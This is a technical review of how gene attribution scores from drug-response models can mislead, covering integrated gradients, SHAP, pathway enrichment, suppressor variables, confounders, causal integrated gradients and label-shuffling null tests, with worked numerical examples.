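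A response model for a single treatment produces one list of gene scores per patient, so the scores can't be standardised across compounds. The nearest substitute is to divide each gene's difference between responders and non-responders by the standard deviation of its scores. This removes the advantage of genes with widely varying expression, but it can give a high rank to a gene whose effect on the predictions is tiny but consistent. Reporting both the raw and standardised differences shows which genes' ranks depend on standardisation.

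### Cut-offs and filters

*Enabling Single‐Cell Drug Response Annotations from Bulk RNA‐Seq Using SCAD* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes SCAD, a model that learns from bulk data on cell lines and predicts which individual cancer cells a drug will kill. To find marker genes for cetuximab, the researchers averaged each gene's signed scores over the test cells in five folds and kept the top 5% and bottom 5%, roughly 1,070 of 10,684 genes. They then kept only genes whose expression differed significantly between cells predicted to be sensitive and cells predicted to be resistant. This left 70 genes with higher expression in the sensitive cells and 43 with higher expression in the resistant ones.

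A percentage cut-off keeps the same number of genes however good the model is. Here it removed about nine tenths of the genes. The second step removed about nine tenths of the rest using an ordinary comparison of expression between two groups of cells, so the final list depends as much on that comparison as on IG scores.

This affects how to read the study's main supporting result. Earlier work had reported 30 genes with higher expression in patients whose disease stayed under control for longer on cetuximab and chemotherapy, and 19 of them were among SCAD's 70. Random lists of those sizes would share about 0.2 genes on average. But all 30 belong to one expression programme, EpiSen, and the labelled test cells were 60 with very high EpiSen scores and 60 with very low ones. The model separated these groups well, so comparing predicted-sensitive with predicted-resistant cells amounted to comparing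 high-EpiSen with low-EpiSen cells, which would turn up EpiSen genes without any attribution method. When Zheng and colleagues retrained the model, included cells with intermediate EpiSen scores and compared the top and bottom tenths of its predictions, the overlap fell to two genes.

Another approach is to run the statistical test on the attributions themselves. Jeong, Choi and Kim (2026), in *scMILD*, took this procedure from scDEAL, an earlier model of drug response in single cells, and applied it to a model that separates hospitalised from mild COVID-19 patients by their blood cells. scMILD gives each cell an attention score, which is its weight in the classification of the patient's sample. They used IG to divide the attention scores of one type of immune cell, the CD14⁺ monocyte, among 3,000 genes, and then

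1. took the absolute value of every score,
2. rescaled each cell's scores to the same total and took logarithms,
3. compared high-attention monocytes from hospitalised patients with the remaining monocytes, using a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether one group's values tend to rank higher than the other's,
4. kept genes with an adjusted p-value below 0.01, a log₂ fold change above 0.25 or below −0.25, and a detection rate above 10%.

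The changes in importance between the two groups correlated at 0.97 with the changes in expression. Jeong and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model picks up the known signature of severe disease, but their procedure would produce such a correlation from almost any model. Because they used raw counts and a baseline of zeros, a gene that averages 20 counts in one group and 10 in the other would get average absolute scores of 20|*w*| and 10|*w*| from a linear model with weight *w*. The ratio is 2 whatever the weight, so a linear model with random weights would yield nearly the same fold changes.

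The informative genes are the exceptions. *IRF7*, which controls part of the antiviral response, had a log₂ fold change of 0.16 in expression but 0.67 in importance, and for *TYROBP* the figures were 0.05 and 0.86. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the model has identified genes that regulate others. This is plausible, but ruling out an effect of the network's design would require the same analysis of an untrained or scrambled network, as in the ChemProbe study.

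Taking absolute values in step 1 also makes negative fold changes harder to interpret. A negative fold change means only that a gene's scores were smaller in size in the high-attention cells. It doesn't show that the gene counted against severe disease. This applies to *CST3*, whose fold change of −1.02 Jeong and colleagues call strong negative importance.

The p-values also need care because the test treats every cell as independent, although thousands of cells may come from one patient. Averaging the scores within each patient before comparing patients gives a p-value that applies to patients. Bulk response models avoid this problem because they have one profile per patient.

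### From genes to pathways

The simplest score for a pathway is the sum of its genes' scores in each patient. If the genes are co-expressed, this sum can be more stable than the individual gene scores. For the two identical genes from earlier, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all give the same predictions. In a patient one unit above the baseline in both genes, the gene scores differ between the three models, but their sum is always 1. Taking absolute values before summing removes this agreement and gives totals of 1, 1 and 5. Sums also tend to be larger for large pathways, and a gene that belongs to five pathways counts in all of them.

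Enrichment testing instead checks whether a pathway's genes appear among the top genes more often than expected by chance. In the simplest version, the researcher counts the overlap between the top list and the pathway, then calculates how often a random list of the same length would overlap at least as much. The researcher draws the random list from a pool of genes called the background.

Suppose a model uses a panel of 1,000 immune genes, including all 100 genes of an interferon pathway, and 8 of its top 50 genes belong to that pathway. If the background is all 20,000 human genes, a random list of 50 would contain 0.25 pathway genes on average, and the chance of 8 or more is below one in a billion. If the background is the panel, the expected number is 5 and the chance of 8 or more is about 12%. The first probability is so small because the panel was already rich in pathway genes, so it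 isn't evidence that the model ranks those genes above the rest of the panel.

The background should therefore contain the genes that could have reached the list, which are usually the model's inputs. After a filter like SCAD's, it should contain only genes that could have passed the filter. The p-values also need correcting for the number of tests, because testing 2,000 pathways at a 5% threshold would produce about 100 false positives even if no pathway mattered.

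A second version uses the whole ranking and needs no cut-off. *Explainable AI for Cancer Drug Response Prediction* (Ciaperoni, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the unweighted formula. The program goes down the ranked list of *m* genes, adds 1/|S| for each gene in the pathway *S*, and subtracts 1/(m − |S|) for each gene outside it. The enrichment score is the furthest the running total gets from zero. In a list of ten genes, a three-gene pathway scores 0.86 if its genes rank 1st, 2nd and 4th, and 0.24 if they rank 2nd, 6th and 9th. The choice between signed and absolute means also matters here, because a pathway with some genes at the top of a signed ranking and others at the bottom can look unremarkable, while an absolute ranking puts all of them near the top.

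Both versions usually calculate the probability of a chance result as if genes were independent. But co-expressed genes tend to enter a list together, so a single signal can look like ten separate hits, and even an untrained network can yield enriched pathways.

The name of a significantly enriched pathway can also mislead. In the SCAD study, the three most enriched processes among the 70 sensitivity genes all concerned neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. But the cells analysed came from a cultured head and neck cancer line, which contains no neutrophils. Pathway databases name a gene set after the setting in which researchers described it, but other cells use many of the same genes.

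### Finding the top genes in the literature

Papers often support a ranking by noting that earlier studies had linked its top genes to the disease. For example, in *Machine learning–guided multimodal profiling defines perturbed immune states*, Berlin, Mirzaei and colleagues (2026) used a network that distinguishes 66 cancer patients from 11 healthy donors by their blood immune cells. They ranked genes by summing absolute IG scores over all cells, which favours genes active in the most common cell types. The Human Protein Atlas, a public database, lists 22 of the top 40 genes as prognostic markers in at least one of the four cancers they studied, and another 7 as prognostic in other cancers.

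Whether 22 of the 40 genes is a lot depends on what share of randomly chosen genes would qualify, which the main article doesn't give. If the share is 30%, a random 40 would include 12 qualifying genes on average, and 22 or more in about one of every 1,200 draws. If it is 50%, the average is 20, and about a third of draws would include 22 or more. The total of 29 should be compared with an even higher share, since it counts markers in any cancer. The random genes should come from the model's inputs, here genes that vary between blood cells, and ideally match the top genes in expression level and in how often researchers have studied them.

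The atlas's prognostic markers are also used to predict something different. They forecast how long patients live from expression in their tumours, whereas this model separates patients from healthy people by their blood. A gene also counts as a match whether its high expression goes with longer or shorter survival. Published evidence about mechanism can often be used to support either direction too. Berlin and colleagues cite evidence that *CH25H* and *THBS1*, two genes with raised expression in their patients, promote tumours and evidence that they suppress them, and describe these roles as context-dependent. That may well be right, but it means that almost any finding about either gene would have had support.

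A fairer test fixes the list of expected genes in advance and compares how many the ranking recovers with how many a control recovers. Connell and colleagues did this with the known protein targets of compounds, comparing trained, untrained and scrambled networks. Even a good result mainly shows that the model has recovered known biology. It provides little evidence about the unfamiliar genes in the ranking, which are usually the reason for making it.

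### Rules and pairs of genes

A score for each gene can't show that two genes work together. Suppose one model multiplies two expression values, F = x₁x₂, and another averages them, F = (x₁ + x₂)/2. For a patient at (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), both models output 1 and IG gives each gene 1/2. But setting gene 2 to zero lowers the first model's output to 0 and the second's only to 1/2.

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue for explanations that keep such combinations. Their method, ILLUME+, learns a simpler local approximation of a trained model and extracts decision rules from it. They applied it to boosted decision trees that classify cancer cell lines as sensitive, intermediate or resistant to a drug. The data covered 20 drugs, with about 500 cell lines for each. One rule for the lung cancer drug erlotinib predicts resistance when six genes fall within certain ranges, including relatively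 high *PSEN2* and low *EVL*.

To find pairs, they calculate lift, which is the share of rules containing both genes divided by the product of the two genes' individual shares. If two genes each appear in 10% of rules and appear together in 4%, the lift is 0.04/(0.1 × 0.1) = 4. Lift favours rare genes. If two genes each appear in only one of 500 rules, and it is the same rule, their lift is 500. ILLUME+ builds each of its internal features from at most two genes, so some pairs may appear together because of the method's design.

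For every drug, the 1,000 pairs with the highest lift had more pathway overlap than the 1,000 with the lowest. Pair scores from SHAP achieved this for only 40% of drugs. A stricter test gave a much weaker result. Ciaperoni and colleagues linked the genes into a network weighted by lift and checked whether genes from pathways related to each drug's mechanism were more tightly connected than matched random sets. About 8% of pathways passed at p < 0.05 in the sensitive class and 6.5% in the resistant class, when chance alone would give 5%. They argue that strong interactions needn't stay within known pathways. That is reasonable, but if so, known pathways can't provide much support for the new pairs.

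The case for looking beyond single genes is stronger than the evidence for these particular pairs. Also, 15,672 genes form about 123 million pairs, too many to distinguish between using data from a few hundred patients. ILLUME+ reduces the number by selecting genes before training. Its single-gene scores were more stable than those from SHAP and from LIME, another attribution method, but the study didn't compare them with IG scores.

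### An AI agent that reads a model's signatures

AI agents can now use these explanations too. Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) describe *Medea*, an AI agent that plans an analysis, uses biological databases and models, including COMPASS, as tools, searches the literature and weighs the results. For each of the 298 IMvigor210 patients, Medea predicted response to the checkpoint inhibitor atezolizumab and wrote a report explaining its prediction. The report could include the immune concepts that COMPASS ranked highest. Medea's predictions were up to 23.9% more accurate than those of language models working alone.

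In one case, COMPASS predicted that a woman would not respond, although her tumour had many mutations and was full of immune cells, both of which usually favour response. Medea gave more weight to COMPASS's prediction than to the literature on mutations, and her cancer progressed. Sui and colleagues also report that, in one subgroup, Medea made correct predictions for up to 50.9% of the patients COMPASS had got wrong. Judging whether Medea was more accurate overall also requires the number of patients COMPASS got right and Medea got wrong. The results also depend on which version of COMPASS Medea used, because COMPASS's developers had access to outcomes from IMvigor210 and trained only some versions without them.

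Medea's reports can count the same evidence twice, a weakness that the accuracy figures don't reveal. In one case, Medea based its prediction partly on COMPASS's predicted response and partly on COMPASS's scores for killer T cells and interferon signalling, but COMPASS calculates its predicted response from those same scores. The names of the concepts can also cause errors. In this cohort, COMPASS's B-cell score tends to be high when B-cell genes are low, so an agent that reads only the score's name and value would get the biology backwards.

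## Why a gene the model relies on may not affect response

A high IG score shows that a model relies on a gene, not that changing the gene's activity would help patients. P(response | gene high) is the response rate among patients whose gene activity happens to be high, while P(response | do(gene high)) is the rate that would follow if a treatment made it high in everyone. The gene's causal effect is P(response | do(gene high)) − P(response | do(gene low)). Response models learn from patients whose genes nobody altered, so they estimate P(response | gene high), which can differ greatly from P(response | do(gene high)).

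### Credit shared among co-expressed genes

Suppose ten T-cell genes rise and fall together, and a linear model gives each of them a weight of 0.1 and an unrelated gene a weight of 0.5. If a patient is one unit above the baseline in all eleven genes, each T-cell gene scores 0.1 and the unrelated gene scores 0.5. The unrelated gene ranks first, although the T-cell genes together contribute 1.0, twice as much.

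The low ranks of the T-cell genes depend partly on how many of them the gene panel contains. If the designers had kept only one, the retrained model could give that gene the whole weight of 1.0, and it would rank first even though the tumours were the same.

Equal scores also don't show which gene affects response. One of the ten might drive response while the other nine are only correlated with that gene, or none of the ten might affect response. A ridge penalty could give them the same scores in both cases.

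Adding up the scores of co-expressed genes restores the group's rank. Similarly, Bontonou and colleagues spread each gene's score over the genes it correlates with, which recovered nearly all the relevant genes in simulated pathways. Neither approach can identify the one gene in a group that affects response.

### Genes that cancel noise

A suppressor variable improves a model's predictions although it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the reading for gene A is the sum of a signal that determines response and some noise that doesn't, and gene B measures only the noise:

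response ← signal → gene A ← noise → gene B

The model A − B recovers the signal exactly. For a patient with A = 3 and B = 2, and a baseline of zero, the IG scores are 3 for gene A and −2 for gene B. Gene B's score is two thirds the size of gene A's, but knowing B alone wouldn't help predict who will respond, and changing it in the tumour wouldn't help any patient.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model subtracts the part of blood pressure that age explains, and age gets a score even though it doesn't affect the disease. Something similar could happen with tumours if some biopsies come from lymph nodes, which are full of T cells in any patient. A model might correct its *CD8A* reading by subtracting a B-cell gene that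 marks lymph-node tissue. The B-cell gene would then get a negative score, and a reader could easily conclude that B cells hinder response.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how large a suppressor's weight can be. Their example has two inputs, and only the first carries the signal. If the inputs' noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation *c*, the best possible classifier weights the inputs in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. In one of their settings (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5), the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative input's, and they note that it can be more than twice as large.

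Unlike weights, IG scores don't depend on the units of measurement. With the average profile as the baseline, the suppressor's scores in that setting vary about half as much between patients as the informative input's, and in a two-input model of this kind they can never vary more than the informative input's. With more genes, a suppressor can rank first. Suppose ten T-cell genes all contain the same signal and the same noise, and the model subtracts gene B from their average. In the patient above, each T-cell gene scores 0.3 and gene B scores −2, so a ranking by absolute score would put gene B first even though it is the only gene unrelated to response.

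IG correctly shows that the model's output depends on the value entered for gene B, but the score isn't evidence that the gene is linked with response. Haufe and colleagues say a method has the statistical association property if every input it gives a significant non-zero score has a statistical association with the outcome. IG, SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation all lack this property. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found experimentally that many popular methods do badly when suppressors are present. Removing genes from the model doesn't expose a suppressor either, because the predictions get worse without it.

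In the analysis by Wilming and colleagues, the methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all use the statistics of the data as well as the model. The simplest, the pattern method, replaces each input's weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the example, the output equals the signal, which does not covary with gene B, so gene B scores zero.

In a linear response model, the difference in average IG score between responders and non-responders also distinguishes suppressors from genes associated with response. It equals the gene's weight times the difference in its average expression, so for a perfect suppressor it is zero apart from sampling error. In a deep network it may not be zero, because a gene's gradient can vary with the other genes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025)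 extends the pattern idea to deep networks with PatternLocal, which approximates the model linearly around one sample and then converts the approximation's weights into a pattern. PatternLocal gave fewer false positives than other methods on a benchmark of synthetic images, but this may not carry over to gene expression data, which have far more inputs and fewer samples.

It is hard to say how often suppressors appear in gene rankings. Haufe and colleagues say they are widespread in real data, but support this with examples rather than counts. Few genes would be perfectly unrelated to response, and a few hundred patients are too few to distinguish a weak association from none. Comparing the expression of every top gene between responders and non-responders is a practical precaution. A gene with a high score and no visible difference may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination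 with another gene.

### Common causes

A gene can also predict response because something else affects both:

gene reading ← T cells in the tumour → response

Suppose half of all tumours are rich in T cells, and 45% of patients with such tumours respond, compared with 15% of the rest. One gene is highly expressed in 80% of the T-cell-rich tumours and 20% of the others but has no effect on response. Among patients with high expression, 80% have T-cell-rich tumours, so 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 15% = 39% respond. Among those with low expression, 21% respond. A good model without a better measure of T cells would rely on this gene, and IG would rightly give it a high score. But a drug that switched the gene on in every tumour would leave the overall response rate at 30%.

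Tumour purity, the share of cancer cells in a sample, can affect many genes at once, because genes that only cancer cells express have lower readings in less pure samples. If the less pure samples contain more immune cells, and those patients respond more often, all these genes will seem to make response less likely. The biopsy site can mislead in the same way. Liver samples contain RNA from *ALB*, the gene for the blood protein albumin, so if patients with liver metastases respond less often, a model may learn to predict non-response from *ALB* expression. The same error is much harder to spot with a less familiar gene.

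Sequencing batch can make a gene predict response even though the batch is unrelated to the patient's biology. If a hospital with a 40% response rate uses a laboratory kit that overstates one gene's expression, and a hospital with a 20% rate uses another kit, that gene will predict response in the pooled data. Testing the model on a new cohort usually exposes this error, because the kit used there is unlikely to be linked to response in the same way. It doesn't expose an effect of cell composition, because T cells are associated with response in the new cohort too.

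Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing patients within one site and batch, or by giving the model estimates of each sample's cell types. In the example, comparing only the T-cell-rich tumours would show a 45% response rate whatever the gene's expression level. However, these adjustments can erase a real effect. *CXCL13* attracts immune cells, which may be partly how it affects response, and holding the number of immune cells fixed would remove that part of the effect. T cells also produce *CXCL13*, so causation probably runs in both directions. Expression measured once, before treatment, can't show how much of the association comes from each direction.

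### Causes behind the genes that the model reads

Some genes affect response but score close to zero because the model reads their effects instead:

regulator → target → response

A transcription factor is a protein that switches other genes on or off. Suppose each unit of a transcription factor's expression adds two units to a target gene's expression, and higher target expression raises the chance of response. The model gives the target a weight of 1 and the transcription factor a weight of 0. In a patient with the transcription factor at 1 and the target at 2, IG from a baseline of zero gives the target 2 and the transcription factor 0. The zero is correct, because changing only the transcription factor's input value wouldn't change the prediction. But raising the transcription factor's expression by one unit in the tumour would raise the target's by two, which would raise the chance of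 response.

The RNA of a transcription factor's target genes can be a better sign of its activity than its own RNA, because many transcription factors become active through chemical changes to the protein, which RNA sequencing doesn't measure. A model may therefore rely more on the target genes. This makes a low IG score weak evidence against a causal role, which is a problem for drug discovery because the upstream gene may be the better drug target.

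### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should give credit to inputs the model doesn't use. The choice is explicit in SHAP, which has to fill in values for the genes it treats as unknown. Interventional SHAP takes these values from reference patients without regard to the known genes, while observational SHAP uses values typical of patients who have the same values for the known genes.

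Suppose a model uses only gene 1, F = x₁, and gene 2 has a correlation of 0.8 with gene 1. A patient is one standard deviation above average in both. Interventional SHAP gives gene 1 a score of 1 and gene 2 a score of 0. In observational SHAP, if both genes follow a normal distribution, knowing only gene 2's value raises the expected value of gene 1 to 0.8. Averaging over the two orders in which the genes can become known gives gene 1 a score of 0.6 and gene 2 a score of 0.4, although the model never uses gene 2.

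Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the interventional version, as do Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, both arguing that the observational version credits irrelevant inputs. The "intervention" here changes a model input, not a gene in a tumour. In a linear model, the interventional scores equal IG scores with the average profile as the baseline, so IG belongs with the interventional version. Critics of that version object mainly to its unrealistic mixed profiles.

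Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by both versions, then replaced up to ten features, in ranked order, with their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more. An applicant who wants a different decision from this model needs to know which features it uses.

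Their second test used real gene expression from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and trained a lasso model to predict it. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one at each point in the list, and both beat a random order. An Elastic Net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and so spreads weight among co-expressed genes, did about as well with interventional scores as the lasso did with observational ones. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop.

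This is good evidence about shared credit, because spreading the credit recovered genes that the lasso had dropped. It is little evidence about the other problems, because Chen and colleagues computed the simulated response directly from the model's input genes, with no unmeasured cell types or batches that affected both the genes and the response.

Observational scores don't reliably remove suppressors either. In the A − B example, if the signal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the patient's observational score is 1.25 instead of 3 for gene A, and −0.25 instead of −2 for gene B.

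An attribution that is true to the data therefore reflects associations at best. For a response model, it makes more sense to use IG to find which genes the model relies on and to test each gene's association with response directly, since that test doesn't need an attribution method.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

IG can also mislead about the model itself. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a score can reveal how the output would change if one input moved slightly from its current value. For example, would the predicted chance of response rise or fall if a patient's *CXCL13* were slightly higher?

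Two models of a single gene show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the patient's value is 2.

- Model 1 stays at 0 until the gene reaches 1, then rises by 1 per unit.
- Model 2 rises by 2 per unit until the gene reaches 1, then falls by 1 per unit.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient, so by completeness the gene's score is 1 in both. Raising the gene slightly above the patient's value increases the output of model 1 but decreases that of model 2. The scores don't reflect this difference because they include gradients from parts of the path far from the patient.

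The theorem generalises this example. It needs three conditions:

1. The method satisfies completeness, and when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, the method scores each input from its own function alone. IG and SHAP meet this condition.
2. The input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. With many reference patients, some of them must lie outside it.
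3. The family of possible models is rich enough. For any chosen behaviour within that range, it must include models that behave this way there, whatever the other inputs are, and that consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks qualify.

Under these conditions, any test that uses only the input's score to decide between any two behaviours, such as rising and falling, has a specificity of at most 1 minus its sensitivity. A test with 80% sensitivity therefore has at most 20% specificity, which is no better than guessing with a weighted coin.

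These are worst-case figures for the whole family of models, and training might produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's attributions to infer whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all, for changes of up to a tenth of the input's range. IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment, while plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data. None of the datasets contained thousands of genes measured in a few hundred patients, so the size of the problem in response models is unknown.

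Despite the theorem, a non-zero IG score still proves that the model's output depends on the gene somewhere on the path. IG also gives the right direction in a linear model. For very small changes, the gradient at the patient's profile is enough for a reliable answer.

To test larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly with different values. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a smooth enough model reacts to small changes in a group of ten inputs. Checking a single gene takes fewer runs. Entering 20 values of the gene for each of the 298 patients in IMvigor210 takes 5,960, so checking the top 50 genes takes 298,000. The resulting curves show whether a higher value raises or lowers each prediction. They still describe only the model, and they hold every other gene fixed, whereas a real change in a tumour would affect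 other genes too.

### Causal Integrated Gradients

In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to account for how a change in one gene changes others. Their method, CIG, needs a graph with an arrow from each regulator to the genes it controls. The graph can't contain loops, although real gene regulation does. For every gene with at least one regulator, CIG also trains a small model to predict the gene's expression from the expression of its regulators.

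The paper describes this as routing the integration path along the graph, but the profiles at which CIG evaluates the model lie on the same straight line that IG uses. What changes is who gets the credit. At each step, CIG splits a gene's movement into the part that its regulators predict and the remainder. The gene keeps the credit for the remainder, and the credit for the predicted part goes to the regulators. In its simplest form, the score is

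CIGᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(drᵢ/dα) dα + Σⱼ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xⱼ)(∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

Here *sⱼ* is the predicted expression of gene *j*, *rᵢ* is the part of gene *i*'s expression that its regulators don't predict, and the sum runs over the genes that gene *i* regulates. A longer version of the formula also assigns credit to the regulators of regulators.

If the target in the earlier regulator example is at 3 instead of the expected 2, IG gives the target 3 and the regulator 0. CIG gives the regulator 2 and the target 1. The total is the same, so completeness holds. But CIG gives the regulator a score even though the model never uses it, so CIG scores no longer measure reliance. Michiels and colleagues accept this and say the method isn't meant for debugging a model.

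With the right graph, CIG can give a suppressor a score of zero. If the graph had an arrow from gene B to gene A, gene B would get −2 for its direct effect and +2 for its effect through gene A. In a tumour, however, the two genes would more likely share noise because of the tissue in the sample than because one regulates the other. A graph of gene regulation would then not have that arrow, and gene B would keep its score of −2.

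#### The interferon-beta experiment

The main test on real data used blood immune cells from eight people with lupus. An earlier study had treated some of each person's cells with interferon-beta, a signalling protein that triggers antiviral defences, and left others untreated. Michiels and colleagues trained a small network to tell treated from untreated cells by the expression of 6,941 genes. They built the graph from OmniPath, a database of known interactions. They kept the better-supported links and removed 399 of them to break loops, which left 11,737 links among 3,792 genes. The other 3,149 genes had no links, so for them CIG works just like IG.

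No one knows the full list of genes that drive the response to interferon-beta. As a substitute, the researchers used the transcription factors that SCENIC, a program, inferred to be active from expression data and known DNA-binding patterns. For each cell type, they ranked genes by how much their attributions differed between treated and untreated cells. CIG ranked the factors SCENIC had flagged much higher than IG or DeepSHAP (a relative of DeepLIFT) did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large.

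CIG did worse at finding the genes whose expression changed most. Among the top ten genes for each cell type, 94% to 100% of those chosen by IG and DeepSHAP were differentially expressed, compared with 34% to 52% for CIG. This is roughly as expected, because CIG shifts attribution upstream to regulators, whose expression often changes less than that of their targets.

The result is encouraging, but the test compared the ranks of the flagged transcription factors with those of all other genes, not just other transcription factors. A method that favoured transcription factors in general would also do well, and CIG moves credit to genes with outgoing arrows in the graph. In one type of monocyte, the genes that only CIG put in its top 100 included *STAT1*, *STAT2* and *IRF1*, which carry the interferon signal, but also *MYC* and *CTCF*, which influence many genes in most cells. In a separate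 simulation, CIG picked out different regulators for cells at different stages of development, which suggests that it does more than copy the graph. Michiels and colleagues recommend laboratory tests of any gene that CIG highlights.

#### If the graph is wrong

The researchers also deliberately introduced errors into the graph in a test on simulated cells with known regulators. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100, CIG scored 97.8 with the correct graph. The table shows its scores after changes to the links among the genes that drive the simulation.

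| Change to the links | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False links added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversed links cause the most error because they shift attribution from regulators to their targets. False links cause little, and Michiels and colleagues suggest this is because the small prediction models learn a weight near zero when the two genes are unrelated in the data. That may not hold in bulk tumour samples, where two T-cell genes correlate across tumours whether or not one regulates the other. A false link between them could get a large weight, and CIG would then treat a correlation due to shared cell type as gene regulation.

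Missing causes can also make CIG's estimates less accurate. In another simulation, the researchers removed one of a gene's two regulators from the graph, and the typical error in the effects that CIG traced through that gene rose from about 29% to between 74% and 79%. In a response model, the missing cause could be something no gene graph includes, such as the biopsy site. Sample size is another obstacle, because a bulk response model would have to learn thousands of links from a few hundred patients, whereas the interferon-beta experiment had 17,448 cells for training.

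## Testing a ranking against chance

Sorting 15,672 gene scores always puts some genes at the top, even if the model has learned nothing about response. To test whether the top scores are meaningful, researchers break one link in the data or the model, recompute the scores, and check whether the original scores stand out from the new ones. The recomputed scores form a null distribution, or null for short. The claim being tested depends on which link is broken.

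| Null | What it breaks | What it keeps | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled response labels, with retraining | Every gene's link to response | Expression levels, co-expression, the training procedure | Training found a real signal, and the gene's score reflects it |
| Untrained network | Everything the model learned | The patients' profiles, the baseline, the network's design | The score depends on training |
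| Random gene sets matched on expression | The choice of genes | The genes' typical expression levels | The list is more than a list of active genes |
| One shuffled gene column, with retraining | One gene's link to response and to all other genes | The gene's range of values | The model gains from this gene or from its co-expression with others |
| Knockoff genes | Each gene's own link to response | Co-expression | The gene carries information that the other genes lack |

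### Shuffling the response labels

The most direct way to create a null for a response model is to shuffle the outcomes among patients at random. The expression profiles stay the same, so a gene can predict the shuffled outcomes only by chance.

1. Shuffle the labels among patients of the same cohort and cancer type, including the patients held back for scoring.
2. Repeat every step that used the labels. This covers gene filters, tuning, the split into folds, training, and the baseline if it is an average non-responder.
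3. Compute IG scores for the held-back patients, and take each gene's difference in average score between the shuffled responders and the shuffled non-responders.

Retraining is essential because a network can find accidental patterns in any set of labels. If the researcher kept the original model and shuffled the labels only at step 3, the null would not account for those patterns. The researcher can keep any pretraining that used no outcomes and, for a model like COMPASS, repeat only the fine-tuning.

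The restriction in step 1 matters whenever response rates differ between cohorts. Suppose a study pools 100 bladder cancer patients, 20 of them responders, with 100 melanoma patients, 40 of them responders. A pigment gene is high in every melanoma and low in every bladder tumour, but is unrelated to response within either cancer. It is high in 40 of the 60 responders (67%) and 60 of the 140 non-responders (43%). Shuffling response labels across all 200 patients would bring both figures to about 50%, so the real gap would look unusually large. Shuffling within each cancer always leaves 40 responders in the melanoma group, so every shuffle gives the same 67% and 43% as the real data, and the gap no longer looks unusual.

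Statisticians call this requirement exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, every shuffled dataset must be as likely as the real one. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) discusses it for genetic studies. Known differences in biopsy site or sequencing batch also require shuffling within groups, although very small groups allow few distinct shuffles. Shuffling within groups can't correct for an unrecorded cause. A gene that only marks the number of T cells in a tumour will still score above chance, because T cell numbers are associated with response.

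Scoring unseen patients matters because networks can memorise random labels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on shuffled labels until they got more than 95% of the training images right, while their accuracy on new images stayed at chance. Suppose a response model memorises its training patients, giving 0.95 to those labelled as responders and 0.05 to the rest. By completeness, the total IG scores of the two groups then differ by 0.90 on average whether the labels are real or shuffled, so the real scores would hardly stand out. In unseen patients, a model trained on shuffled labels has an average difference near zero, and only a model that has learned something general does better. Averages of absolute scores don't shrink like this, because a model trained on shuffled labels still moves each prediction up or down.

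A network trained on shuffled labels can produce importance scores similar to those from real labels. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, examined P-NET, a network whose internal units stand for genes and pathways. It uses the mutations of 1,013 prostate cancer patients to predict whether the cancer has spread, and its developers scored the units with DeepLIFT. In 51 networks trained on shuffled labels, prediction fell to chance, but the importance scores stayed on a similar scale and correlated at 0.48 with the scores from real labels. The similarity was largely due to the network's wiring, because units with more routes through the network tended to score higher whatever the labels.

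Esser-Skala and Fortelny then subtracted the shuffled-label scores from the real ones. *AR*, the androgen receptor gene, which is central to prostate cancer, stayed well above zero. *TP53*, a well-known cancer gene that had scored highly before the correction, fell below zero. They also trained P-NET on data from four cancers, where the raw scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.83 between cancers and the corrected ones at −0.02 to 0.47. They interpret the drop as a sign that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. That is plausible, although subtracting one noisy score from another also lowers correlations. They reviewed 25 biology-inspired models and found only one whose developers had compared results with those from shuffled labels.

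### From shuffles to p-values

Let *m* be the number of shuffles and *b* the number in which a gene scores at least as high as it did with the real labels. The p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

If 4 of 999 shuffles give *CXCL13* a score at least as high as its real one, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. A two-sided test compares absolute scores instead.

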